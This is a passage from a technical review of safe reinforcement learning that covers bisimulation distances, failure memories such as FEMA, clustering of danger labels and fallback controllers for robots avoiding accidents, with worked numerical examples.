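Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong stopped the explosion by capping the length of every embedding, using the bound above. To counter collapse, they rewarded the agent for reaching states it had predicted poorly, and they required the embedding to hold enough information to work out which action had led from one state to the next. In a pole-balancing task, they shrank the range of angles that earned a reward to 1% of its usual size. The earlier method, Deep Bisimulation for Control, performed poorly, while the capped version did about as well as a conventional learner. When they added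 irrelevant random inputs, the conventional learner failed too, but the capped version with the exploration reward still solved the task. They warned that discarding information that seems unrelated to the task could lead to unsafe decisions in situations the agent has not seen.

Collapse remains a problem for newer methods. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, replace the observed reward with a prediction that always includes some random variation. They prove that this keeps the expected spread of the states above zero even where every reward is zero. That helps the network keep learning, but because the guaranteed spread comes from noise, the agent can't use it to tell which of two unexplored doorways has a pit behind it.

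Averaging rewards can also give two different states a distance of 0. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions at random. In one state both actions earn 0, and in another they earn +100 and −100. Both states average 0, so d_π is 0 if the next states match. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compare the rewards action by action and average the differences afterward, which puts these two states 100 apart. But the formula draws the two actions independently, so when the state with +100 and −100 is compared with itself, half the draws pair a gain with a loss, and the distance is again 100. In theory, this means an exact repeat of a state may not be its nearest entry.

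Zhang and colleagues also define a distance between state-action pairs, which is the more useful change for a safety filter. Under this definition, driving on at A and driving on at B are 9 apart even if the policy always turns back. But the network learns these distances from recorded actions, so it has no data for this one if the robot has never driven on.

Zhang and colleagues put their formula into two existing methods and tested them on nine simulated control tasks with camera images. Each original method did worse on seven of the nine tasks than the same learner did without a state distance. With the new formula, one method did better than that learner on eight tasks and the other did better on all nine. They ran each version only three times and measured reward, so the results give little evidence about whether the new distances separate safe states from dangerous ones.

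### What helped in the large comparison

Most papers on these methods report only the final reward of a system with several new parts, which makes it hard to tell whether the distance itself helped. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of these parts in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*. They compared five methods that learn a distance with two that do not, on 20 simulated control tasks with numerical inputs and 14 with camera images. They also added distractions, such as random numbers and background photographs or videos, to create 370 combinations of task and noise.

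Besides reward, they measured how well each embedding ignored noise. Let P be the average distance between two observations of the same underlying state with different noise, and N the average distance between two randomly chosen observations. Their score, the denoising factor, is (N − P)/(N + P). It is 1 if noise makes no difference, and 0 if observations of the same state are as far apart on average as randomly chosen ones. They also trained some embeddings on the distance objective alone, using data that a separate agent had collected.

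The two methods without a learned distance were strong competitors, and Deep Bisimulation for Control was consistently the worst. SimSR was the best method on numerical inputs, mostly because of self-prediction and normalization rather than its learned distance. Self-prediction trains the embedding so that a model can predict the next embedding from the current one and the action. Normalization keeps the embedding's numbers on a common scale. DeepMDP, which uses self-prediction and reward prediction without a distance objective, scored 168 out of 1,000 on a difficult object-turning task. Adding normalization raised its score to 926, about level with SimSR.

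Training on the distance objective alone removed some noise, but less than self-prediction did. Adding it to self-prediction generally did not improve results. Luo and colleagues suggest several reasons. The original bisimulation distance is unaffected by irrelevant noise, but the version tied to a policy can be affected by it, even when the policy is optimal. The learned versions also rely on approximate models and on rewards collected under older policies.

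Self-prediction with normalization is therefore a better starting point for an embedding than a learned bisimulation distance. It may also be better for safety, since a model has to represent the floor's edge to predict a fall, whether or not the fall changes the reward. The study did not test this, and its noise score wouldn't show whether an embedding distinguishes hazardous states from safe ones, because two randomly chosen observations rarely include a hazard. An embedding could score close to 1 and still give doorways A and B almost the same position.

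### Distances between descriptions

Language-model agents often describe each state in words, embed the descriptions with a text encoder, and compare the embeddings. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings and is highest when they point the same way. This method works poorly for physical quantities.

Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 encoders on phrases such as "5 meters" and "8 meters". In two popular encoders, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because the first two phrases both contain ".5". On questions about which of two quantities was closer to a third, the encoders' similarity scores gave the right answer 68% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best encoder reached 75%, and larger or newer ones were not clearly better.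 The similarity scores also did not reliably match equal quantities written in different units. Learning new weights for the parts of the embedding raised average accuracy on unseen examples only from 67% to 68%.

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) reports an even weaker result. Across 13 encoders, average accuracy was 54% on questions that depended on a number in the text, where guessing would again score 50%. A memory that stored "0.4 meters from the edge, moving at 0.4 meters per second" as a sentence would therefore work badly for the ledge robot.

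A designer can keep the numbers out of the text and compare them separately. Another option is to have the language model write down what the numbers imply, such as "the robot can stop in time". The encoder then has to distinguish that sentence from "the robot cannot stop in time", which is also difficult. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives the example of a sentence about a polar bear study that could help fight obesity. A good encoder should rate a paraphrase of that sentence as much more similar to it than its negation is, but most of the encoders tested did not.

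Text distances can still work when the important differences have names, as they did in the simulated rooms of Agentic Episodic Control.

### Measuring differences in harm

A distance for a safety filter should preserve differences in harm, but it need not preserve differences in appearance or average reward. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* defines harm precisely by labeling a proposed action a hazard if the backup controller cannot recover after the robot takes it. Let h(s, a) be the probability that action a is a hazard in state s. States s and t should be close for action a only if h(s, a) and h(t, a) are nearly equal.

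Turning back has h = 0 at both doorways, while driving on has h = 0 at A and 0.1 at B. The filter can therefore share experience of turning back between the doorways, but not experience of driving on. The plank that fails once in 22 crossings and the detour would also separate, because h is 1/22 for the plank and 0 for the detour.

One could include harm in the bisimulation formula by setting the reward to −1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ would then determine how much later catastrophes count. With γ = 0.9, a catastrophe 20 steps away counts for only 12% as much as an immediate one, while with γ = 0.99 it counts for 82%. Setting γ to 1 would weight them equally, but repeatedly applying the formula would no longer be guaranteed to converge to a single answer.

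No distance can separate states that give the filter the same observation, as with the ledge robot's broken speed sensor. *Latent Safety Filters* describes earlier work that identifies a second limitation, where a failure is visible once it happens but has no visible sign beforehand. A hidden crack in the plank could cause such a failure, and detecting the crack would require another sensor.

Learning such a distance also requires examples of harm. If every recorded action ended safely, every label is 0 and the harm-based distance collapses, as a reward-based one does. Until the memory contains real or simulated failures, the designer has to rely on physical knowledge, such as the time to the edge, or on how familiar a situation looks.

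## Remembering failures and steering away from them

Failure Episodic Memory Alert (FEMA) is a training method for robots that stores only accidents, such as falls and collisions. Miao designed it for walking robots, which fall often in early training. Episodic control mostly copies past successes, while FEMA compares several possible actions with stored accidents to avoid repeating them.

### How FEMA scores an action

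When an episode ends in an accident, FEMA stores the episode's last K steps. For each step, it computes H, the discounted return from that step until the accident. One network embeds the state, a second embeds the action, and a third combines the two into a joint embedding φ(s, a).

Another network, the risk head, uses φ(s, a) to estimate how dangerous the action is. It learns to predict −H, standardized within each batch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This training also adjusts the embeddings.

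Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it stays upright, K is 5, and there is no discounting. The five stored steps have returns of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so their risk targets are about −1.4, −0.7, 0, 0.7 and 1.4. The estimated risk rises as the fall approaches. But the risk head never trains on steps from successful runs, so a risk of 0 means "average for an accident", not "safe".

At every step of training, the agent then does the following:

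1. It draws N candidate actions from its policy.
2. It finds the stored steps whose state embeddings lie within a distance ε of the current one.
3. It keeps the few with the lowest returns.
4. It gives each candidate the score S = D − λρ and takes the action with the highest score.

D is the combined distance between the candidate's joint embedding and those of the stored steps. The risk head outputs ρ, and λ is the weight on ρ.

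### When the least familiar action wins

Suppose λ = 1 and the policy proposes three actions.

| Candidate | Distance D | Risk ρ | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 |

The agent chooses C, the action least like anything in its memory, although the risk head rates B as safer. It would choose B only if λ were above 12.5.

C could be far from every remembered fall because the robot has often done it safely, or because the robot has never tried it. FEMA stores no successes, so it cannot distinguish the two. The risk estimate of 0.3 doesn't help much either, since the risk head extrapolates from falls that look nothing like C.

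In a simulator, C is often a good choice. A fall there wastes only computing time, and early in training most familiar actions lead to falls anyway. If C also ends in a fall, FEMA stores it and scores similar actions lower in the future.

On a real robot, the same choice can be dangerous. Suppose every remembered fall happened while driving forward, and C is a sharp turn at full speed that would tip the robot over. FEMA ranks the turn higher until the robot has tipped over at least once.

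Because the candidates come from the policy, they are usually not far from what the robot normally does. Drawing more candidates weakens this protection. The largest of 5 draws from a bell curve averages 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 50 averages 2.2. This may partly explain Miao's finding that more candidates did not reliably improve learning.

A designer could limit the problem by capping D, since once an action is clearly unlike the remembered falls, more difference adds little. With a cap of 0.5, C's score drops to 0.2 and B wins. A familiarity test would go further and reject C unless something similar had ended safely.

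### Faster learning, and probably fewer falls

Miao added FEMA to three standard learning algorithms, SAC, PPO and CrossQ, and tested them on four walking tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The table shows the gains in sample efficiency, measured by how much sooner the robot reached the plain algorithm's best average return with FEMA.

| Task | SAC | PPO | CrossQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 33.62% | 1.98% | 48.74% |
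| Walker2d (two legs) | 61.86% | 44.54% | 47.41% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 45.00% | 25.45% | 50.98% |
| Ant (four legs) | 17.54% | 11.86% | 8.33% |

The mean gain is 33.11%. The highest average return over five random seeds also rose in all twelve cases, so FEMA did not make the robots too cautious to perform well. Some of these increases were small compared with the variation between seeds. With CrossQ on Ant, for example, the return rose from 4,876 to 5,083, with standard deviations above 700.

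Miao also compared FEMA with EMAC, the method from *Solving Continuous Control with Episodic Memory*, and writes that EMAC did poorly on all four tasks. On Walker2d, however, EMAC's best return was 4,538, above plain SAC's 4,103 and close to the 4,729 of SAC with FEMA. On Ant, EMAC reached only 833, compared with 4,175 for plain SAC. EMAC builds on a different learning algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of remembering failures instead of successes.

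Miao measured returns, learning speed and episode length but did not report how often the robots fell, though the episode lengths allow a rough count in one case. Between 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, CrossQ's Humanoid episodes averaged 431 steps without FEMA and 829 with it, out of a maximum of 1,000. If these averages cover all the training in that period, the 100,000 steps made up about 232 episodes without FEMA and 121 with it. At most 100 episodes can have lasted the full 1,000 steps, so the robot fell at least 132 times without FEMA and at most 121 times with it.

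For the other tasks, higher returns are weak evidence of fewer accidents. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, trained a network to predict catastrophes and penalized the agent for approaching them. In the Atari game Seaquest, their agent scored much higher than an ordinary agent but lost lives at about the same rate.

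Miao also trained a two-legged robot to climb stairs with 10 cm steps, using 4,096 simulated copies that shared their experience. The real robot then reached the top in about 7 seconds. Plain PPO could not climb reliably after the same amount of training, and it transferred so badly to a second simulator that Miao did not try it on the real robot. The trial shows that a policy trained with FEMA can work on hardware, but not whether it falls less often there than one trained with plain PPO.

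The remaining tests, all on Hopper, showed that the retrieval radius, the choice of the worst cases and the timing of updates all mattered. Adding new failures to the memory after every 200 or 300 accidents, instead of every 100, hurt learning later on. None of these tests measured the effects of D and ρ separately. The risk head could run without any lookup, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from comparing actions with remembered falls.

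### How many steps before an accident count as dangerous

The choice of K determines which situations FEMA treats as warnings. Beohar and Melnik (2022), in *Planning with RL and episodic-memory behavioral priors*, faced the same choice with a simulated racing car. They first let the car drive straight at constant speed until it left the track, as it always did because the track curves. They marked a fixed number of frames at the end of each episode as unsafe and all earlier frames as safe. In the next phase, the car drove straight in states resembling the safe frames and tried random actions in states resembling the unsafe ones.

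After further training, the car chose actions by the values of similar remembered states, which it found by comparing the last three observations instead of only the current one. On a track it had not seen, it drove at about half the speed of a human expert and completed 93.3% of the course, compared with 11.8% for SAC. These results depend on the whole system, so they don't show that the number of unsafe frames was right.

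No fixed K suits every accident. Suppose the ledge robot makes ten decisions per second and its brakes slow it by 1 m/s each second. At 1 m/s it needs 0.5 m to stop, a distance it would cover in 5 steps without braking. At 2 m/s it needs 2 m, or 10 steps. If K is 5, every stored step of a fast fall comes too late for braking to help. If K is 10, the record of a slow fall includes several steps from which the robot could still have stopped, and these will cause false alarms.

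In their experiments with balancing a pole on a cart, Lipton and colleagues initially labeled only a few steps before each catastrophe as dangerous. In the runs that went badly, the network predicted danger exactly 5 moves before the pole fell or the cart left the screen, when it was too late to recover. They settled on labeling 20 steps. In a simpler game about walking on a hill, 5 were enough.

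Some mistakes happen long before the failure they cause. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that a Pong player may lose a point because of an error made hundreds of frames earlier. A K large enough to include that error would also label hundreds of harmless frames as dangerous. FEMA's graded risk targets reduce this problem, because the earliest stored steps usually get the lowest risk, but they don't identify which step was the mistake.

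People can mark the dangerous moment, but they need a rule for choosing it. For *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector for robots, annotators marked when they would have taken over. If a robot got stuck, they waited a few seconds before marking a failure. *FailPatch* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to mark the earliest visible mistake, before the failure becomes irreversible. The earlier mark is more useful for a filter that needs time to act.

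*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) examined what happens when a detector treats every step of a failed run as a failure, including steps where the robot was still doing well. The researchers labeled steps as dangerous from the first clear deviation until the robot recovered, or until the run ended if it didn't, so even successful runs could contain dangerous steps.

The detectors' scores measure how well they ranked failing steps above normal ones in unfamiliar tasks, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With a robot policy called π₀, a detector trained on whole-run labels scored 76.6, and the full method scored 90.5. With another policy, OpenVLA, the full method scored slightly lower than that detector, 63.0 to 64.7. A simple network trained only on step-by-step labels for 15% of the training runs scored 61.8 with π₀, so precise labels alone did not explain the improvement. The full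 method also learned from erratic or frozen movements and chose the most uncertain runs for people to label.

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, identify dead ends without counting steps. They define a dead end as a state from which a bad outcome will follow whatever anyone does. They give a reward of −1 for a patient's death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return of treatment a in state s if all later treatments are the best possible. Then −Q(s, a) is the lowest achievable probability of death after that treatment. If this probability is 1 for every treatment, the patient is in a dead end.

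They also limit how often a policy π may choose a treatment:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q(s, a)

If a treatment leads to death with probability 0.8 even with the best later care, a doctor following this rule would choose it at most 20% of the time. For the ledge robot, the same definition would place the start of the dead end at a different distance for each speed, without needing a K. But estimating Q requires records of what happened when robots braked, because if every robot in memory kept driving forward, we can't tell which falls were avoidable.

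Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to records of hospital patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They estimated that 12% of the treatments given to patients who later died had reduced their chances of survival. Some of these treatments were given as early as 24 hours before death.

### The need to fail first

A failure memory needs examples of failure. Saunders and colleagues point out that an agent without a model of the world avoids a catastrophic action only after trying it or something similar. FEMA collected 100 failures before each memory update in the Hopper tests and 2,500 in the stair-climbing simulation.

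Letting an agent fail and then learn from it may be acceptable when failures do little harm, but not when a robot might injure someone on its first attempt. *LEAF* (2026) let robot agents retry 57 tasks that they had failed, such as sorting cubes by color. Within three attempts, agents with a full record of their earlier tries solved 36 of the tasks, compared with 14 for agents that started fresh each time.

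Designers can instead cause failures on purpose. *FailSafe* (2025) generates them automatically by disturbing correct robot movements in a simulator, and pairs each one with a checked recovery action. In *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), Li, Lei and colleagues steered a real robot arm by remote control into the kinds of failure they expected, such as pushing a fragile object into a wall. Collecting these examples, along with demonstrations of the task and of recoveries, took 30 to 60 minutes per task.

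One system trains a network to predict failures a few steps ahead and another to take over when the predicted risk is too high. This reduced failures during training by 73.1% on a real robot arm and 43.6% in simulation, though the simulated system still failed in about 880 to 3,400 episodes per task over a million steps. The system uses trained networks instead of nearest-neighbor lookups, but its results support the idea that a robot can learn from failures staged in advance.

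A memory of failures can also include near misses, which are far more common than accidents. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, cite a large study of everyday driving that recorded hundreds of crashes and thousands of near-crashes. They caution that the danger of a near miss is hard to judge. Cars often come within 1.5 seconds of a collision without crashing, and researchers have not agreed on a threshold. If a memory stores every near miss as a failure, its filter will raise many false alarms in ordinary traffic.

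A human supervisor can create near misses by stopping the agent just in time. Saunders and colleagues had a person watch an agent play Atari games for 4.5 hours and block every catastrophic action. They then trained a network to imitate the person's decisions. The agent went on to learn Pong and Space Invaders without a catastrophe. In Road Runner, its death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The researchers had chosen catastrophes that a last-moment action could prevent, and they estimated that other games would require years of human supervision.

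An agent can also use examples supplied by others. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) gave a simulated agent 38 short demonstrations of approaching a deadly area and 38 of safe movement. The agent received a penalty when its last few observations were similar enough to the dangerous demonstrations. Its episodes lasted 129 steps on average with a similarity threshold of 0.25 and 135 with a threshold of 0.60, compared with 115 without the memory. With a threshold of 0.95, which only very close matches could reach, they lasted 108.

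The agent almost never reached its goal with any of these thresholds, so the memory mostly just helped it survive longer. An earlier version that compared single images did worse, with episodes of only 61 steps. That version imposed a small penalty at every step, so the agent could get the most reward by dying early. FEMA avoids this particular problem because it changes which action the agent takes without changing the rewards.

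The failures can also come from weaker versions of the same agent. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 episodes after training. They trained a network on the falls of earlier versions to predict which starting positions were dangerous. When they tested the positions it picked, they found a fall after a median of 33 episodes, compared with about 10,000 when they replayed the starting positions of past falls. Most of the benefit therefore came from generalizing beyond the stored cases.

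Uesato and colleagues note that this approach is not enough if the final agent fails in ways that earlier versions did not. A beginner's driving record may contain many missed bends at low speed but no skids at speeds only a skilled driver reaches.

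## Grouping states and labeling the groups

A memory that stores every state the agent visits grows with each step, so each lookup has more entries to search. Designers can shrink it by merging similar states into clusters. Each cluster usually stores the average position of its members (its center), the number of states it has absorbed, and one value or danger label for all of them. In a new situation, the agent finds the nearest center and uses that cluster's label. A few recorded accidents or safe drives can therefore label many other states as dangerous or safe.

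Pooling can also improve estimates. *A Biologically Interpretable Cognitive Architecture for Online Structuring of Episodic Memories* (2025) reports that an agent in small grid worlds predicted what follows a state more accurately when it averaged over larger clusters. Accuracy also rose with purity, the degree to which a cluster's members were really the same place.

### Merging entries to save space

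Agostinelli, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Memory-Efficient Episodic Control Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Online k-means*, added clusters to Model-Free Episodic Control and Neural Episodic Control. Their online k-means memory stores states individually until it is full. After that, it merges each new state s, with return R, into the nearest cluster:

- c ← (nc + s) / (n + 1)
- Q ← (nQ + R) / (n + 1)
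- n ← n + 1

Here c is the cluster's center, Q is its stored value and n is its count. If a fall worth −100 is added to a cluster of nine crossings worth +10 each, the cluster's value drops to −1. If the cluster already has 999 such crossings, the same fall lowers its value only to 9.89.

The method also has a dynamic version, which subtracts 1/N from every count at each update, where N is the size of the memory. A new state replaces a cluster whose count reaches zero. This keeps the memory up to date, but in a memory of 50 clusters, a cluster that records a single fall can disappear after 50 updates if the agent does not return to it.

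Clusters helped most when memory was scarce. On a pole-balancing task with room for 50 entries per action, Neural Episodic Control scored 326 with dynamic clusters and 161 when it deleted the least recently used entry. With room for 10,000 entries, deletion did better, 309 to 265. In the Atari game Q\*bert, with 100,000 entries per action, dynamic clusters cut the score of Model-Free Episodic Control from 4,930 to 1,140. Agostinelli and colleagues suspect that merging erased small differences between images, and suggest considering the stored values when forming clusters.

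*Model-Free Episodic Control with Online State Aggregation* (Pinto, 2020) describes an agent that merges each new state into the nearest stored entry if the two are close enough and the entry's value is within 100 of the new return. A fall worth −100 would stay separate from a crossing worth +10, but a fall worth −80 could merge with it. Each merged entry counts as several neighbors in a lookup, so a large cluster keeps its proper weight.

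In six Atari games, light merging saved memory and barely lowered the average score. But in Q\*bert and Space Invaders, any merging lowered the best scores the agent reached. Pinto suggests that very high scores depend on fine details, such as small projectiles. The average score can therefore barely change while the memory loses details that matter only occasionally, and many dangers are details of this kind.

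### Spreading risk to new states

In *Safe reinforcement learning using risk mapping by similarity*, Serrano, Morales and Hernandez-Leal (2019) extended danger labels to newly discovered states. Their algorithm works in discrete settings, such as a map divided into cells. It compares each new state with known risky ones and infers its risk from how similar they are. It then turns the inferred risk into a signal that adjusts the reward, which an ordinary learning algorithm can use.

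After falling from one cell, the ledge robot can learn to avoid the neighboring cell without falling there too. However, adjusting the reward does not prevent the robot from entering that cell, so it may still take the risk if the goal is valuable enough. The researchers say the method also depends on similar states having similar risk. That assumption would be false if the neighboring cell had a railing.

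*Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) trains an embedding to place unsafe states close together and stores their embeddings in a failure memory. When the current state's embedding is near a stored one, a second component checks the proposed action.

Other recent systems use groups without comparing individual memories. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) rounds each continuous state to a point on a grid and looks up which actions are safe there. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) sorts recorded robot failures into named types so people can see what goes wrong most often.

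### Practicing where a fall does no harm

Copying a danger label from one situation to another can be a mistake even when the two work the same way. A robot that slips off a plank on the floor is unharmed, but the same slip from a high plank could destroy it. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, avoid this mistake by transferring knowledge of what an action does, but not whether it was safe. They compare their method, Analogous Safe-state Exploration, to practicing tightrope walking a few feet above the ground.

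The designer gives the agent analogies between state-action pairs. A function α matches each possible next state of one pair with its counterpart for the other, such as "one step along the low plank" with "one step along the high plank". A number Δ limits how much the probabilities of these next states can differ:

Σ |T(s, a, s′) − T(s̃, ã, α(s′))| ≤ Δ

The sum runs over all next states s′, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. If the robot slips on 10% of steps on the low plank and 11% on the high one, the sum is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. An analogy is similar in role to a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a quantity can change with distance, but an analogy can also connect places that are far apart.

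The agent starts with a set of state-action pairs that the designer knows to be safe. It works out an optimistic plan for reaching its goal and finds where the plan would leave this set. To learn about an action at the edge, it practices analogous actions inside the set. It adds the new action only after establishing that every possible outcome leaves a safe way back. If the low plank sometimes tips the robot off, the agent learns that the high one could too, and it never steps on the high plank because there is no way back from that fall.

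Roderick and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer can choose, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. They also prove a limit on the number of steps on which it does much worse than the best safe policy. A guarantee for the whole run is much stronger than one for each step, because an agent with a 0.1% chance of a dangerous action at each step has a 63% chance of taking at least one within 1,000 steps.

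In return, the agent needs a lot of information in advance:

- the reward for every action, including which actions are immediately dangerous
- a starting set of safe state-action pairs, within which it can move around freely
- the analogies and their limits Δ
- a number τ such that every possible outcome of an action has at least that probability

The last item, a minimum fall probability, is necessary because no number of clean trials can rule out an arbitrarily rare fall. If falls have a probability of at least 0.1 wherever they are possible, the chance of seeing 44 clean steps where a fall is possible is less than 1%. If the minimum is 0.001, the same confidence takes about 4,600 clean steps.

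The proof also assumes that the agent can travel between safe states reasonably quickly. It must also be able to practice for every return path it needs, using analogies with Δ no larger than τ/4. Under this limit, every possible outcome of one action has a possible counterpart for the other, because a missing counterpart would make the sum at least τ. With τ = 0.1, the limit is 0.025, so the two planks qualify.

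Roderick and colleagues tested the method in a grid world and a simple platform game, and it reached no unsafe states in either. MBIE, the unrestricted learner they built it on, reached an average of 85 unsafe states in the grid world and 83 in the game. R-Max, which explores exhaustively, reached 5,016 and 542. In the game, positions on the same type of surface, such as ice or sand, counted as analogous. If a designer treated wet and dry concrete as the same surface, Δ could be too small and the guarantee would no longer apply.

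### Two fatal states among fifty

Suppose a cluster holds 50 states, and driving forward always leads to a fall in two of them and never in the other 48. The cluster's mean risk for driving forward is 2/50, or 4%. A filter that blocks any action with a risk above 5% therefore lets the robot drive forward from all 50 states.

None of these states has a risk of 4%. If they all did, the robot would fall about 40 times in 1,000 drives, which the designer would have accepted by choosing the threshold. The mixed cluster also produces about 40 falls if the robot visits its states equally often, but a filter that recognized the two fatal states could prevent every fall. If the robot's route changed so that half its visits were to those two states, it would fall 500 times, but the label would still be 4%.

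Safe experience can make a cluster's label less protective. If the cluster has 10 states and two are fatal, its mean risk is 20% and the filter blocks it. Adding 30 more safe states lowers the mean to 5%, and the filter then lets the robot through.

Another option is to label each cluster with the maximum risk of its states. For a cluster of 48 safe states and 2 fatal ones, that label is 1, so the filter catches both fatal states but also blocks all 48 safe ones. Larger clusters are also more likely to contain a wrong record that triggers a block. If one safe drive in 1,000 has a false "fell" label, a cluster of 50 safe states has a 5% chance of containing at least one, and a cluster of 500 has a 39% chance.

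A compromise between the mean and the maximum does not help much. *Learning to Avoid Risky Actions* describes an agent with an adjustable "daring factor" that sets how much the worst results count. If the filter gives the maximum a weight of w and the mean a weight of 1 − w, the estimated risk is 0.04(1 − w) + w. This exceeds 5% when w is above about 1%, and the filter then blocks all 50 states.

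Researchers who need guarantees generally prefer the worst case. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) assigns a worst-case value of zero to any cluster that contains an unsafe state. In *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with averaging. In one of their examples, an action leads to a certain state with probability 0.1 from one of the two states in a group and 0 from the other. Averaging records 0.05, while an interval keeps the range from 0 to 0.1.

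They prove that the best and worst cases computed from such intervals enclose the true probability of reaching a target, such as an accident. Averaging can give a probability that is too low or too high. In another example, the highest achievable probability of reaching the target is 0.6, but averaging gives 0.5 with one grouping and 1 with another. On standard benchmarks, averaging often led to nearly optimal policies but sometimes to very bad ones.

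A filter can use intervals and still be useful. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) used them with a threshold of 0.05. Its simulated systems met their safety requirements in every test and could still do their tasks.

### What it costs to split the cluster

Splitting the cluster by outcome gives a group of 48 safe states and a group of two fatal ones. However, the filter must assign a new state to a group before its outcome is known, so it has to use distance. Whether this works depends on where the fatal states are.

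Suppose the 50 states lie along a line at positions 0 to 49. If the fatal ones are at 48 and 49, the filter can store just a safe entry at 47 and a fatal one at 48, and the nearest entry gives every state the correct label. If the fatal states are instead at 10 and 39, the safe and fatal groups are both centered at 24.5, so a state's distance to each center cannot show which group it belongs to. The table compares the options for this harder case.

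| What the filter stores | Entries | Missed dangers (of 2) | False alarms (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cluster, mean risk | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| One cluster, maximum risk | 1 | 0 | 48 |
| Both fatal states and the safe center | 3 | 0 | 34 |
| Both fatal states and the safe states on either side of each | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Every state | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Three entries produce many false alarms because most safe states are closer to a fatal state than to the safe center. Six entries avoid this and still use only 12% of the original memory. In two or more dimensions, each isolated fatal state needs more safe neighbors.

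*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) mapped where trained agents failed in three simulated control tasks. Many failures formed solid blocks, often in similar places for agents trained with different algorithms. Others were scattered points, which clustering can easily group with nearby states where the agent doesn't fail.

Splitting groups can also make an agent more capable. In a grid world described in *Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (2026), all states in a group had to share the same action probabilities. A large group forced the agent to choose at random and could leave it stuck, while smaller groups let it move on.

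But splitting a group does not help when the outcome is random. Suppose a plank fails on 10% of crossings from the same starting state. Separating the successes from the falls creates two entries that match every future crossing from that state equally well. The correct risk is the mean of the unsplit group, 10%.

*Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) lets situations share a memory if a single action is nearly the best choice in all of them. Suppose driving forward is worth 1 from a safe state and 0 from a fatal one, while braking is worth 0.9 everywhere. Braking then loses at most 0.1 in any of the 50 states. A designer who accepts that loss can keep the cluster whole and always brake. If braking is worth only 0.5, it loses 0.5 in the safe states, and splitting the cluster makes more sense.

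The paper proves that finding the best grouping for a fixed number of memory slots is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Its system for language-model agents, DeMem, splits a slot only when the data show that its members need different actions. In a test on long conversations, DeMem split slots in 4.6% of the cases it handled, and human annotations supported 85% of those splits.

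Waiting for proof is reasonable when a mistake means a wrong answer in a conversation, but not when it means a fall. Before the theoretical version of DeMem relies on its evidence, it tries each action in each situation at least

8 log(4NAt² / δ) / γ²

times, where N is the number of situations, A the number of actions, t the number of steps so far, δ the accepted chance of error and γ the smallest difference in reward to detect. With 50 states, two actions, 25,000 steps and δ = 0.05, this comes to 234 trials even if γ is 1, the largest possible difference. For the two fatal states, that would mean 468 falls.

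A safety memory can give each fall its own entry from the start and merge it with safe states only after someone shows that the record was wrong. *ProbeAgent* (2026) groups the failures of language-model agents with similar caution. It keeps splitting groups until the failures in each one are similar enough or only one is left. A language model then describes what each group has in common, and the system accepts the description only if it fits every member and none of the nearest failures outside the group. Because this check uses only failures, an accepted description can still fit safe behavior.

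## Handing control to a trusted policy in unfamiliar states

A memory has no label for a situation unlike any of its entries, however carefully a designer splits its groups. In 2012, García and Fernández published PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning), an algorithm that tests whether a situation is familiar and hands unfamiliar ones to a trusted controller. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes an earlier system, built by Hailu and Sommer in 1998, that called a teacher whenever the current state was too far from every neuron in its network, and then added a neuron for the new situation. García and Fernández turned this idea into an explicit definition of risk in PI-SRL and tested it on four tasks.

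### Known and unknown states

Each case in the PI-SRL memory stores a past state sᵢ, the action aᵢ to take there, and an estimate V(sᵢ) of the return that follows. García and Fernández call a state known, with a risk of 0, if its nearest case lies within a Euclidean distance θ, and unknown, with a risk of 1, otherwise. A risk of 1 means that the agent has no case close enough to copy, not necessarily that it is in danger. Because the test ignores the proposed action, it can detect a reckless action in a known state only afterward, if the action leads to an unknown state.

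In the first phase, the agent copies a safe but mediocre controller, the baseline. The memory starts empty. In every unknown state, the baseline acts and the agent stores the state and action as a new case. In known states, the agent repeats the action of the nearest case. In the car-parking task, nearly every action came from the memory after 40 to 50 trials.

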